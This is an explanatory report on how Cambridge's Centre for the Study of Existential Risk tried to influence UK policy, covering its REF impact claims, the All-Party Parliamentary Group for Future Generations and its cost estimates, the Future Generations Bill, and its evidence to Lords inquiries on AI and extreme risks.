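# How Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Combined Research with UK Policy Work

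## What is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and how does it approach policy work?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks and ways to reduce them. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist and House of Lords member Martin Rees, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the centre in 2012. Their aim, still quoted on CSER's *About us* page, was "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards securing a long-term future for the human species. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. The centre works on biological and environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence (AI), and the general problem of managing extreme risks from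 technology.

Private donors funded CSER at the start. Tallinn gave the seed money, and CSER later announced two more sponsors, the investor Victoria Elenowitz and Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most. In the same announcement, CSER said that the European Research Council had rejected its grant application in the final round. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later backed "A Science of Global Risk", a project under Rees that covered policy as well as research. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the same risks, recommended a grant of $1 million. According to its grant page, *University of Cambridge*, the institute's support made a five-year directorship possible. The historian Matthew Connelly took up that post in July 2023.

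Connelly soon left for Columbia University. In November 2024 the centre advertised for a successor on a one-year contract, and CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* notice made any permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025. The software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg has endowed a professorship of global risk at the centre with a multi-million-dollar gift. Rees described it, in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, as "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". More than a decade after its founding, the centre was still trying to secure its future, so it had good reason to show funders that its work made a difference.

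Amadae was still director in May 2026, when the centre launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons with Helsinki, intended for citizens rather than officials. Amadae argued in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* that Britain's recent reacquisition of B61-12 nuclear bombs may violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other staff work closer to government. Alexandru Marcoci, who runs the master's course, has also held a policy fellowship in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology since 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* profile.

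Two researchers have done policy work at the centre and written about the role researchers should play in politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution, was the founding executive director. He led the centre's establishment from 2013 to 2015 and its major research projects until 2020, then served as acting director from 2021 to 2023. His profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, also lists him as head of a joint programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI, and as an adviser to the UK government up to ministerial level.

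After a degree at Oxford, Haydn Belfield worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and then in Parliament for several Labour MPs, including a member of the shadow cabinet, the opposition's senior spokespeople, who each follow a government minister's brief. He told CSER in an interview that the centre was advertising in 2016 for a project manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research. He started in January 2017. The University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page lists him as a doctoral student working on the history of arms control.

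### Routes into Parliament

The UK Parliament has two chambers: the House of Commons, whose members (MPs) are elected, and the House of Lords, whose members (peers) are mostly appointed. Ministers sit in both, but most MPs and peers are not ministers. Researchers who want to be heard can approach MPs and peers in several ways.

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest in one subject. It registers with Parliament but has no formal powers or public funding. An outside secretariat, made up of individual staff or an organisation, therefore often runs its events, membership list and research.

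Select committees are official committees of MPs or peers. A committee chooses a subject, publishes a set of questions and invites written responses, which are called written evidence. It may also question witnesses in person. At the end it publishes a report, and the government responds. Influencing the outcome is much harder than sending evidence, because the committee need not take up any particular submission and the government need not accept the committee's recommendations.

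The last route is legislation. An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, which has to pass both chambers like any other bill. Few become law, mainly because the government controls most of the debating time in the Commons. Supporters may still think a bill worthwhile for the attention it brings to a subject.

### The Research Excellence Framework

British universities have a financial reason to care about policy work. Public funding bodies allocate research money using the results of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic assessment of research at UK universities. Since 2014, assessors have scored "impact" as well as scholarship. Impact is an effect on, or benefit to, the world outside academia, and explicitly includes effects on public policy. It made up a quarter of the overall score in 2021. Universities argue for their impact in short case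 studies that identify the research, describe what changed because of it and list corroborating sources.

Cambridge submitted CSER's policy work as a case study under philosophy. *Existential Risk* (2021) claimed that the centre's "research and lobbying activity" had led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it. (The university's public summary, the *Existential risk* page, credits only "CSER's work".) The case study credited the centre with creating an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and changing international norms on how AI researchers publish their results and how organisations assess risks. It also described the centre's advice to new research centres and philanthropic funders.

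These are large claims, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Six of the twelve corroborating sources are testimonials, several of them from people who had worked with the centre. Some of the others, such as a copy of the advice CSER sent to the European Commission and web pages about two invitation-only conferences, show only that CSER took part. The case for a change in AI publishing depends on the order of events. In 2018 CSER researchers and others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which suggested that some AI research might need a risk assessment before publication, and in early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed releasing some of its results. This sequence is consistent with the claim but does not show how much the report contributed to OpenAI's decision.

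In the Vatican example, Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired CSER's management board, co-organised a workshop at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in May 2014 and urged the Pope in person to speak about climate change. A report that came out of the workshop partly informed the papal encyclical of 2015. But the encyclical appeared before the centre's first postdoctoral researchers had started work, and Dasgupta's influence probably came more from his own standing than from anything CSER had built. Similarly, the university wrote that the centre inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy, but Belfield co-wrote that report at Oxford, before CSER hired him.

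### The centre's own guide

In July 2021 the centre published *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a manual by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes for researchers who want to influence policy. A shorter version became a book chapter, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024). The chapter opens by claiming that existential risk studies is an "action-oriented" discipline whose researchers must treat policy impact as an essential part of their work. Its brief argument is that people who study catastrophes also look for ways to prevent them, and that prevention requires governments and companies to behave differently.

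The advice comes almost entirely from inside. For the 2021 report the team surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six of them for an hour and a half each, and held a two-hour focus group with 26. They also spoke for half an hour each to one policymaker and one science-policy broker (someone who puts researchers and officials in touch), both of them affiliated to the centre. Nobody from outside evaluated the work. The team also chose its six case studies as examples of success, and one of the interview questions was why the engagement had succeeded. Without failures to compare them with, it is hard to tell which habits made the difference and which were merely present. The six cases are:

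- Cambridge students, with advice from CSER, wrote a paper on how governments represent future generations, and then recruited parliamentarians to form an APPG on the subject.
- Researchers answered an open call for evidence on AI from the House of Lords, drafting their submission together in a shared online document.
- Researchers joined drafting sessions for a future generations bill, which Lord Bird, a peer and campaigner, introduced in the Lords.
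- The centre designed a foresight system with the World Health Organization, to help it anticipate new developments, and coached its staff through the first use.
- Researchers presented recommendations to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the work of government, and kept to a script so as not to miss their main points.
- Researchers held a workshop for people involved in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and submitted a report on it to the United Nations office for the treaty.

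The 2021 report's headings wrongly attributed the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) and the private member's bill to the "UK Government". An APPG belongs to its members, and a private member's bill belongs to whoever introduces it. The 2024 chapter corrected both headings.

In the guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that academics often make the mistake of turning to policy only after they have published. They recommend that researchers think about impact when they design a study, and ask officials what they need to know. They consider this early engagement fully compatible with integrity, even where the research goes on to challenge what officials do. The 2021 checklist adds that the grant application should include a budget for policy work.

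They suggest seeking access through brokers such as the Centre for Science and Policy, the Royal Society or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank listed in the 2021 report under its earlier name, Alpenglow. They also suggest watching official websites for inquiries and consultations, since a proposal is more likely to be considered when someone has just asked for one. Parliament's science office, for example, sometimes invites academics to contribute to its four-page briefings.

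The message should then fit the policymaker's existing aims and language. The 2024 chapter describes changing how a policymaker frames a problem as possible but "a very tall order". The 2021 checklist went further, asking researchers whether they had shown politicians that a recommendation would not lose them votes, and whether their narratives made an emotional appeal. The chapter includes neither question. As safeguards, researchers should label estimates as estimates and explain their assumptions, and anyone who asks for more money for one thing should be able to say what could receive less.

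The authors write that proposals do better when they match a clear scientific consensus. But in its REF case study, the university describes CSER's speciality as consulting experts where data are too thin to forecast a risk, and a clear consensus may well not exist on such questions.

According to the guide, a few parliamentarians who put real energy into an issue are worth far more than a larger group who would vote for it but never make it a priority. It therefore recommends one-to-one meetings, in which the researcher learns what the member cares about and makes sure the member understands the evidence.

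The centre has also worked with organisations outside Parliament and the UK government. In the 2021 report's count of the organisations it had worked with, UK government and parliamentary bodies made up 23 per cent, the same share as civil society. International organisations accounted for 20 per cent, industry for 18 and foreign governments for 16. Each organisation counts once, regardless of how much work it involved, so the figures show how widely the centre spread its efforts but not where it had most effect.

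According to the paper, policy work takes time away from research and publications, and applications for jobs and fellowships usually have a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy engagement. Sometimes nobody uses the advice. Even when a policy changes, researchers can find it difficult to trace their part in it or claim credit. The paper lists the benefits as new contacts, a better reputation for the institution, paid consultancy and the approval of funders, who increasingly look for impact.

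The spreadsheet in which CSER logged its policy engagements also had no column for outcomes. In 2021, Rios Rojas and colleagues recommended adding one for "latest status/final outcome", so that the centre could follow up its engagements and judge whether they had worked. The REF case study, which claimed significant effects on UK and international policy, dates from the same year. The checklist rightly included the question of what would have happened without the researchers' intervention, but Rios Rojas and colleagues did not answer it for any of the six cases. They also did not decide whether the centre should concentrate on fewer policy processes and understand them well or join as many as possible to spread its chances of success, a choice for which it had little basis without a record of outcomes.

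## How was the parliamentary group for future generations set up, and what did it change?

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began as a student research project. In 2016 CSER supported the creation of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, and three of its members then studied how other countries represent people not yet born. They presented the work at CSER's conference on catastrophic risk that year, and the journal *Futures* later published it in a special issue.

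Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) argue in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* that governments neglect future people because they concentrate on short-term concerns. Catastrophic risks make this worse because a country that pays to reduce such a risk bears the cost alone while the whole world benefits, and many of the beneficiaries cannot vote because they do not exist yet. Jones and colleagues assume that society ought to care about future people's interests and leave the philosophical argument to others.

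The evidence comes from institutions in six countries. Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations had an effective veto over legislation, and the office lapsed after a single five-year term, partly because members of parliament felt it interfered in their work. Hungary's commissioner took environmental cases to court, and the office lost most of its powers within four years. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future cannot block legislation, but it has operated since 1993, and the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports. Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians soon abolish a strong institution, while a weak one may not protect anybody. They chose the weak option because they thought a small step was better than none. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the Israeli and Hungarian offices may have lost their powers for other reasons.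 Israel's parliament cited cost, and a new governing party in Hungary was rewriting the constitution.

The paper made seven recommendations:

- MPs and peers should form an APPG on future generations.
- A new law should make the government describe the long-term risks of each of its bills in the accompanying explanatory note.
- Research institutes and think tanks should set up a joint expert panel to advise on policy.
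- Any future British Bill of Rights should include the rights of future generations.
- In the longer term, Parliament should create a joint committee of MPs and peers to check every government bill for its effect on future generations.
- Any institution of this kind should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental ones.
- Civil society should build cross-party support for all of this.

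An APPG was the easiest of these to achieve because, according to the students, it needed only ten interested parliamentarians. It existed before *Futures* had published the paper. In October 2017 the group elected Daniel Zeichner MP as its first chair, with Martin Rees among the officers. CSER (2017) promised to provide the secretariat "in the coming years" and said that parliamentarians had founded the group. When the group launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with 18 members, CSER (2018) wrote that Cambridge students had created it, which fits the facts better. Two students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, coordinated the secretariat. CSER gave them a conference to speak at and hosted the secretariat, and its co-founder Rees already sat in the Lords. This help was substantial, but the university's impact case study overstates it by claiming that the centre created the group.

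### A paid secretariat

Volunteers ran the group for about a year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 members and held an event about every three months, but few parliamentarians attended. Two paid staff then took over. Sam Hilton, who had experience in the civil service and non-profits, worked four days a week. Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defence and foresight, worked one day a week. Natasha Brian joined them full time in spring 2020.

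Charitable funders close to the effective altruism movement paid for the APPG for Future Generations. In its first impact report, the group named the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CSER continued to host the secretariat, and Haydn Belfield gave some of his time. According to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* page, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $60,000 by June 2022.

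The secretariat published two impact reports, the second of them by Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*. Their main figures were:

| | March 2019 to May 2020 | June 2020 to June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 months | 13 months |
| Cost | £38,000 | £63,500 |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | about 1 | about 1.7 |
| Events | 11 | 13 |
| Members | 23, rising to 75 | 80, rising to 108 |
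| Policy successes claimed | 1 | 2 |

Membership in June 2021 was fairly balanced, with 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbench peers, who belong to no party. But joining an APPG carries no obligations, and the secretariat counted only seven MPs as highly engaged. The secretariat met 59 per cent of its own targets in the second period, against a goal of 80 per cent. The largest unfinished project was an inquiry into long-term policymaking, which had taken evidence from former heads of the civil service, former ministers and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton. The secretariat had planned to publish it in early 2021, but it was still unpublished at the end of 2025.

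### The three claimed successes

In April 2020 the House of Lords agreed to set up a special inquiry committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Rees had asked for it with the support of 16 other members of the group. The Lords created only three such committees that year, and each had a year to report. The APPG for Future Generations argued that the inquiry would probably not have happened otherwise, because everyone else was looking only at pandemics.

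The group plausibly played a part in this, since its members made the request. It is less clear how much the paid staff added, because the Lords made its decision early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when national risk planning was an obvious subject, and Rees could have proposed the committee without a secretariat. Hilton's report told funders that the group had "not yet led to any concrete changes in UK policy or law", and cited 2013 research estimating that governments carry out about 40 per cent of select committee recommendations.

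The group's next claim concerned how the government assesses risk. Hilton and Baylon wrote a paper on what Britain could learn from Covid-19 about managing risk, working as research affiliates of CSER with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2020 Cabinet Office staff told them by email that a review of the national risk assessment's methodology would go ahead. In March 2021 the government announced in its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy that it would "review our approach to risk assessment". The deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to that document.

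Brian and Hilton estimated that the group had done 85 per cent of the outside work behind this commitment, and that there was a 67 per cent chance that the government would not have made it without them. They based this partly on attendance at the paper's launch. But the launch was in February 2021, three months after the Cabinet Office email, so it cannot have prompted the original decision. They also admitted that, because success had come so easily, officials might already have been planning to do what they recommended.

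The Scottish claim concerns work that began at an event in Westminster, where the secretariat learned that Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, wanted a future generations law for Scotland. The staff helped her draft a party resolution, introduced her to the Welsh commissioner for future generations, and brought Scottish charities together to support the idea. The SNP conference passed the resolution in November 2020. The party's next manifesto promised a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill, and the Scottish Greens then joined the government with a minister responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner. Brian and Hilton estimated that the group did 95 per cent of the work and that there was a 95 per cent chance it had made the difference.

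In December 2025, Hilton reviewed all three claims in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, published under the name weeatquince (2025). The results in Britain were modest. The government accepted many of the Lords committee's suggestions. Its public risk register had become more detailed, relied less on "reasonable worst-case" scenarios and looked five years ahead instead of two for some risks. The group's paper had raised the last two points. But the register still left out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano, and it did not cover AI risk, although other government documents did. A new head of resilience had no statutory powers, and Hilton found no public change to the rules on spending for long-term resilience. Hilton lowered the rating for this work from high impact to medium and put the group's share at 50 per cent, because others, including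 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had done much to get the changes adopted.

Much less had changed in Scotland. The government consulted on its bill in 2023, and respondents disagreed about whether a commissioner was needed. The government did not go on to legislate. Sarah Boyack, an opposition member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced a separate bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. Hilton cut the rating to low and the estimate of the group's share of the work from 95 per cent to 45. The estimate of counterfactual impact, the difference the group made compared with what would have happened without it, stayed at 95 per cent, which is odd for a change that had mostly not happened.

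### What each success cost

Brian and Hilton told funders in 2021 that the group seemed able to produce a major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. The two periods had cost £101,500 in total, or about £34,000 for each of the three successes.

This assumes that all three would certainly have failed without the group. The secretariat's own estimates for 2020–21 were lower: 95 per cent for Scotland and 67 per cent for the risk review. Together they give 1.62 expected successes, so the £63,500 comes to about £39,000 for each. If the Scottish promise is left out because it had not led to a commissioner or a law, only the 67 per cent chance of having caused the risk review remains. The cost per expected success is then about £95,000, nearly three times the figure given to funders. That could still be good value for a better national risk assessment, depending on how much the assessment improved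 and whether 67 per cent is roughly right.

The cost figures are also too low. The staff accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere, and the secretariat estimated that the first period would have cost about £80,000 at normal salaries, which raises the average for the three successes to roughly £48,000. None of these sums includes the unpaid time given by Rees, Belfield or other parliamentarians' offices.

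In the 2025 retrospective, Hilton explained another problem with counterfactual estimates. If ten organisations each take a step that is essential to a policy change, each can truthfully claim 100 per cent of the counterfactual impact. A funder who supported all ten would pay for the same success ten times. Shares of the work add up to 100 per cent, but somebody has to decide what counts as work, and the estimated share for the Scottish promise fell by more than half in four years.

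The people who made these estimates were assessing their own work for its funders while short of money. They knew far more about their own meetings and emails than about officials' private discussions. Their feedback survey went to people in their own network, and its percentages are consistent with as few as 11 replies. Donors' advisers then repeated the claims. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* page cites the three successes as a track record and gives the attendance at the risk paper's launch as 32 parliamentarians, as well as civil servants. Brian and Hilton's breakdown gives 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and parliamentary staff. The error is small, but it shows that a loosely worded figure can be used as evidence without anyone outside checking it.

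Hilton deserves credit for publishing the estimates and for lowering them later. Most organisations that try to influence policy report only meetings held and newspaper mentions, which Hilton rightly said are not impact.

### The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

The group spent about a quarter of its staff time in both periods on a bill that never became law. Its co-chair John Bird, a crossbench peer and founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, was already planning a British version of the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 by March 2019. That Act requires public bodies to consider the long term and created the Welsh commissioner. Bird's staff wrote most of the bill, using the Welsh Act as a template. The secretariat advised on strategy and drafting, and CSER's researchers also advised on drafting. CSER's case study credits the centre with inspiring the campaign, but there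 is a stronger case for crediting the Welsh Act and Bird's own office.

The Bill would have required ministers to set national wellbeing goals after a public consultation, and public bodies to pursue them. The government would have had to publish an assessment of risks over at least the next 25 years. The Bill also provided for a commission for future generations and a joint committee of both Houses, which Jones and colleagues had recommended as a longer-term aim.

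In March 2020 the government said it could not support the first version of Bird's Bill "as it stands". The secretariat helped redesign it to appeal to Conservatives, who had a large majority in the Commons. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties attended online sessions with young supporters of the Bill. Bird came first in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority, and he introduced the new version in the Lords in May 2021. The Conservative MP Simon Fell took forward a bill in the Commons the next month. According to Brian and Hilton, only three peers spoke against Bird's Bill in the Lords debate, and by October 2021 it had reached committee stage, when members examine a bill line by line.

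The most detailed criticism of the Bill came from two people who shared its aims, John Myers and a co-author writing as Larks. In 2022 they argued that it could harm future generations if it passed as drafted. Its central principle was that public bodies should meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Read literally, this might forbid a policy that harmed future generations very slightly but brought large benefits now. They also feared that opponents of new roads, railways and housing would use the Bill's vague duties to block them, leaving future people poorer. In Wales, they wrote, the Act had led to the cancellation of a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. They also objected that the Bill's operative clauses never mentioned existential risk. They preferred specific reforms, such as a chief risk officer in government,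 to a general duty to think ahead.

Hilton replied that the critics had mistaken the purpose of the Bill. It was a campaign tool with almost no chance of becoming law, and Bird's team had packed it with ideas because politicians are more likely to support a bill that contains one of their own. Hilton agreed that this had made it worse legislation, and that its five separate means of oversight, including the courts, were too many and might well give opponents of new projects more ways to stop them. Hilton still thought the Bill would do more good than harm, and pointed out that departments could decline to carry out an impact assessment if they explained why. The drafters had deliberately left out the term "existential risks", after CSER staff advised them to write "global risks" instead.

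Belfield replied that the Bill was Bird's and that only three or four of its roughly 100 institutional supporters had any plausible link to effective altruism. He said its most important parts were procedures that would nudge politicians to think further ahead while leaving the decisions to them. He also argued that government opposition did not show a flaw in the text, since governments of every party routinely oppose private members' bills.

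Myers accepted that the Bill was unlikely to pass, but argued that a campaign can still spread bad ideas. Nobody had recorded which clauses attracted MPs, and if they had signed up for the most popular and least workable ones, their support would do little for the good ones. This seriously weakens the case for the Bill as a campaign tool, because many politicians evidently liked the general idea, but it is unclear which changes they would vote for. The secretariat had already moved partly towards this view in its 2021 report, which suggested spending less effort on the Bill in its existing form and more on smaller changes that the government might accept.

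### What happened to the group after 2021

Hilton cut back to one day a week or less at the start of 2021, after failing to raise enough money to expand. Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon became the full-time secretariat late that year. The group's work then moved towards Baylon's interests in defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In the weeatquince retrospective, Hilton credited this period with one success, a cross-party group on strategic foresight in the Ukrainian parliament. But Hilton also wondered whether funders had been paying for a while for work that did not closely match their interests, and regretted not warning them more clearly.

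In early 2024 Baylon, the single member of staff on whom the group depended, had to leave for the United States to look after family, and the group had no steady income to pay for a replacement. Without a secretariat, it lost its registration in March 2024. Jones and colleagues had treated longevity as one of the main tests of an institution for future generations, and had warned that politicians tend to close such bodies within a few years. This group ended for lack of staff rather than by a political decision.

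Baylon began to revive the group in mid-2025. That November it registered again with new officers and resumed its events, and in December it held a joint event with the Ukrainian parliamentarians. Hilton had by then left the project. Looking back, Hilton thought that more specific proposals on particular risks might have achieved more than trying to make government think further ahead in general. Work on risk assessment had continued without the group because other organisations had kept pressing the government to do what it had promised.

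## What did the centre tell official inquiries, and was its evidence used?

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 and told it to report by the end of March 2018. The House of Lords' *Call for evidence* (2017) set a deadline of 6 September for all responses and limited each to six sides of A4.

According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, CSER's researchers passed each of the committee's follow-up questions to the colleague who knew the subject best, and got their co-authors' agreement before answering.

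The government answers a committee's recommendations one at a time, so readers can trace some of a submission's influence through the documents. If a committee cites a submission, somebody on the committee or its staff read it and found it useful, though perhaps only to support a view they already held. If a recommendation matches the submission but doesn't cite it, the committee may have got the idea from another witness. Even when the government adopts a policy, officials may have planned the change before the inquiry began.

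### The Lords inquiry into AI

CSER had given Parliament evidence on AI before. The House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2016) from an inquiry into robotics lists a joint submission by CSER, the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project.

*Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) was submitted under the name of Beard, a philosopher at the centre, who had help from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield and Shahar Avin at CSER and from two researchers elsewhere. Beard argued that the committee should consider who benefits from AI as well as how large the benefits are. Beard then discussed the possibility that future advances would pose a catastrophic risk and what governments could do about it, warning that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better. The executive summary does not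 include a request for any particular law, public body or budget.

CSER's sister centre in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent its own evidence. Its director, Stephen Cave, wrote most of it, but CSER noted that its own staff had also contributed, so the two submissions were not fully independent.

The House of Lords committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. In its REF case study, the University of Cambridge gives a footnote in this report as evidence of CSER's influence, but the footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, not Beard's submission.

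That report came out of a workshop that CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute organised. It surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI for cyberattacks, physical attacks and the manipulation of information. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse, and that AI researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, and the committee's report went to print on 13 March. The footnote shows that the committee noticed the paper quickly, but it is weak evidence that the paper influenced the committee's conclusions, which members had probably almost settled by then. The paper's advice to assess some research for risks before publishing it was meant for researchers and companies, so a citation in Parliament could not show whether anyone had followed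 it.

Rios Rojas and colleagues present the 2017 submission as one of their six successes and call it a "white paper", a term that in Britain normally means a government policy proposal. They mention the workshops and media articles that followed, but they don't mention any recommendation that the committee changed or added because of the submission.

### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

The documents cover the Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning in much more detail. Rees had asked the House to create the committee, and he then sat on it with Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Browne was a visiting researcher at CSER, and the university used his testimonial in its REF case study. The centre therefore had links to two of the 12 members. Browne declared his connection at a hearing where Beard was a witness.

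The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) records that the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. CSER supplied two of the submissions, a general paper and one on methods of foresight, according to its *Evidence to the House of Lords Inquiry into Risk Assessment* (2021). Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, also gave oral evidence on biosecurity, and Beard gave oral evidence on technology.

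Five researchers wrote the general paper explicitly on behalf of the centre. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, advised the committee to break any extreme risk into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the human body, travels through transport networks and human contact, and becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it in time. The advantage of this approach is that a government can look for weaknesses that several dangers have in common. Their recommendations included:

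- The government should do more regular and transparent horizon scanning, both within each area of risk and across them.
- Britain should pursue international agreements on extreme risks, and take an early lead on bans and arms control for military AI, especially where it affects nuclear weapons.
- Officials should assess risks at the earliest stages of developing and buying new technology, and somebody should remain accountable for a military system throughout its life.
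- The government should pay for regulation, auditing and academic research that can hold the developers of new technology to account.

Beard's evidence was more pointed. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Beard told the committee that the National Security Risk Assessment, which ranks the dangers facing the country, looked only at the immediate future and treated risks as separate events that arrive from outside. It gave most attention to attacks, less to accidents and very little to weaknesses in whole systems. Because the government classified the assessment, outside experts could not check it.

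Beard also gave an example of the harm this could do. Britain's biosecurity strategy had recommended preparations against any disease, such as stockpiling protective equipment. Policy instead followed the risk assessment, which had singled out pandemic influenza, and the country then faced a coronavirus.

The committee reported in December 2021 and agreed with much of this. It found that the government's process failed to account for long-term and cascading risks, was biased against unlikely disasters and was far too secret. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says the committee cited Beard on the need for foresight work to be open to challenge, and quoted the Avin paper on international agreements.

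Individual points can be traced further in the government's reply, the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in March 2022.

| What CSER's witnesses said | What the committee recommended | What the government answered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain should pursue international agreements on extreme risks | The planned resilience strategy should name the agreements Britain wants and commit long-term funding | Accepted, with the details left to the strategy |
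| Britain should lead on arms control for military AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| The risk assessment looks only at the immediate future | Assess risks over five years, and some over 15 | Up to five years where appropriate, but not for all risks |
| Outsiders cannot check a secret assessment | Publish the assessment except where there is a direct risk to national security | Agreed in principle to share as much as possible |

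CSER's point about international agreements can be traced most fully, because the committee quoted it, made a recommendation on the subject, and had that recommendation accepted. But few people would dispute the sentence it quoted, that national efforts "should also include pursuing international agreements and action". The committee did not take up the more specific request that came next in the Avin paper, on military AI. None of its 30 recommendations mentions AI, although it had held a hearing largely about the subject.

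Acceptance also committed the government to little new action. The government promised to address international agreements in its resilience strategy, and otherwise described work already under way, such as its support for a World Health Organization network to track diseases. It did not name any new agreement it would seek.

The longer time horizon was a more definite change. Officials agreed to assess some risks up to five years ahead instead of two, but said estimates for malicious attacks became too uncertain beyond two. They did not take up the 15-year assessments. CSER's evidence may have helped, but the Cabinet Office had also commissioned a review from the Royal Academy of Engineering and consulted several hundred people. The all-party group's secretariat had also argued for a longer horizon in its own paper on risk management. These documents don't show how much each contributed.

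Across the whole report, the government accepted nine recommendations outright and agreed with 18 in principle. It rejected two, on continuity plans for critical infrastructure and on paying volunteers, and left one, on renaming the civil contingencies secretariat, to another review. It added that it had already identified many of the improvements itself.

The committee's most ambitious proposal was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that recent reports by its researchers and others in the field had included the idea of a chief risk officer. However, Avin and colleagues had not asked for one in their evidence to the committee. Other witnesses had also proposed changes to the structure of government. Ord's *Three lines of defence* recommended that Britain reorganise its management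 of extreme risks on a model from industry. The overlap between these recommendations and the committee's proposal shows at most that the committee had heard a group of researchers with similar views.

The government put off the decision, saying that a new office might weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk. By January 2023 it had created a resilience directorate and a separate crisis unit, both inside the Cabinet Office, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records, but neither was the independent body the committee wanted.

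In the same debate the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). Her remark is stronger evidence of the centre's influence than any of the citations, but it is about Rees, a founder of the centre who also helped to start the inquiry and sat on the committee. A research centre without such a founder could submit equally good evidence and have much less influence.

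The Lords returned to the subject in January 2026, when they appointed a committee on national resilience with a deadline of 30 November. According to Hazards Forum (2026), its remit includes how risks interact and how to involve the whole of society in preparing for them. Both were main themes of the 2021 report.

### Advice on the National Resilience Strategy

While the Lords committee was finishing its report, the Cabinet Office asked the public for evidence for the National Resilience Strategy it was preparing. Eight CSER researchers, including Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, replied on 27 September 2021 with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021). The title page describes it as written "on behalf of" the centre, but the researchers explained inside that the views were their own and might not be shared by everyone at CSER, so it is best read as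 the work of eight experts with the centre's backing.

Maas and colleagues objected mainly to the government's suggestion that it might not be practicable to plan for statistically unlikely existential risks. They replied that a low probability does not make planning pointless. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies prepare for one. Other risks are small in any one year but add up over time. They cited models that put the annual chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17 per cent, which would mean a nearly 60 per cent chance of one during the lifetime of a child born today.

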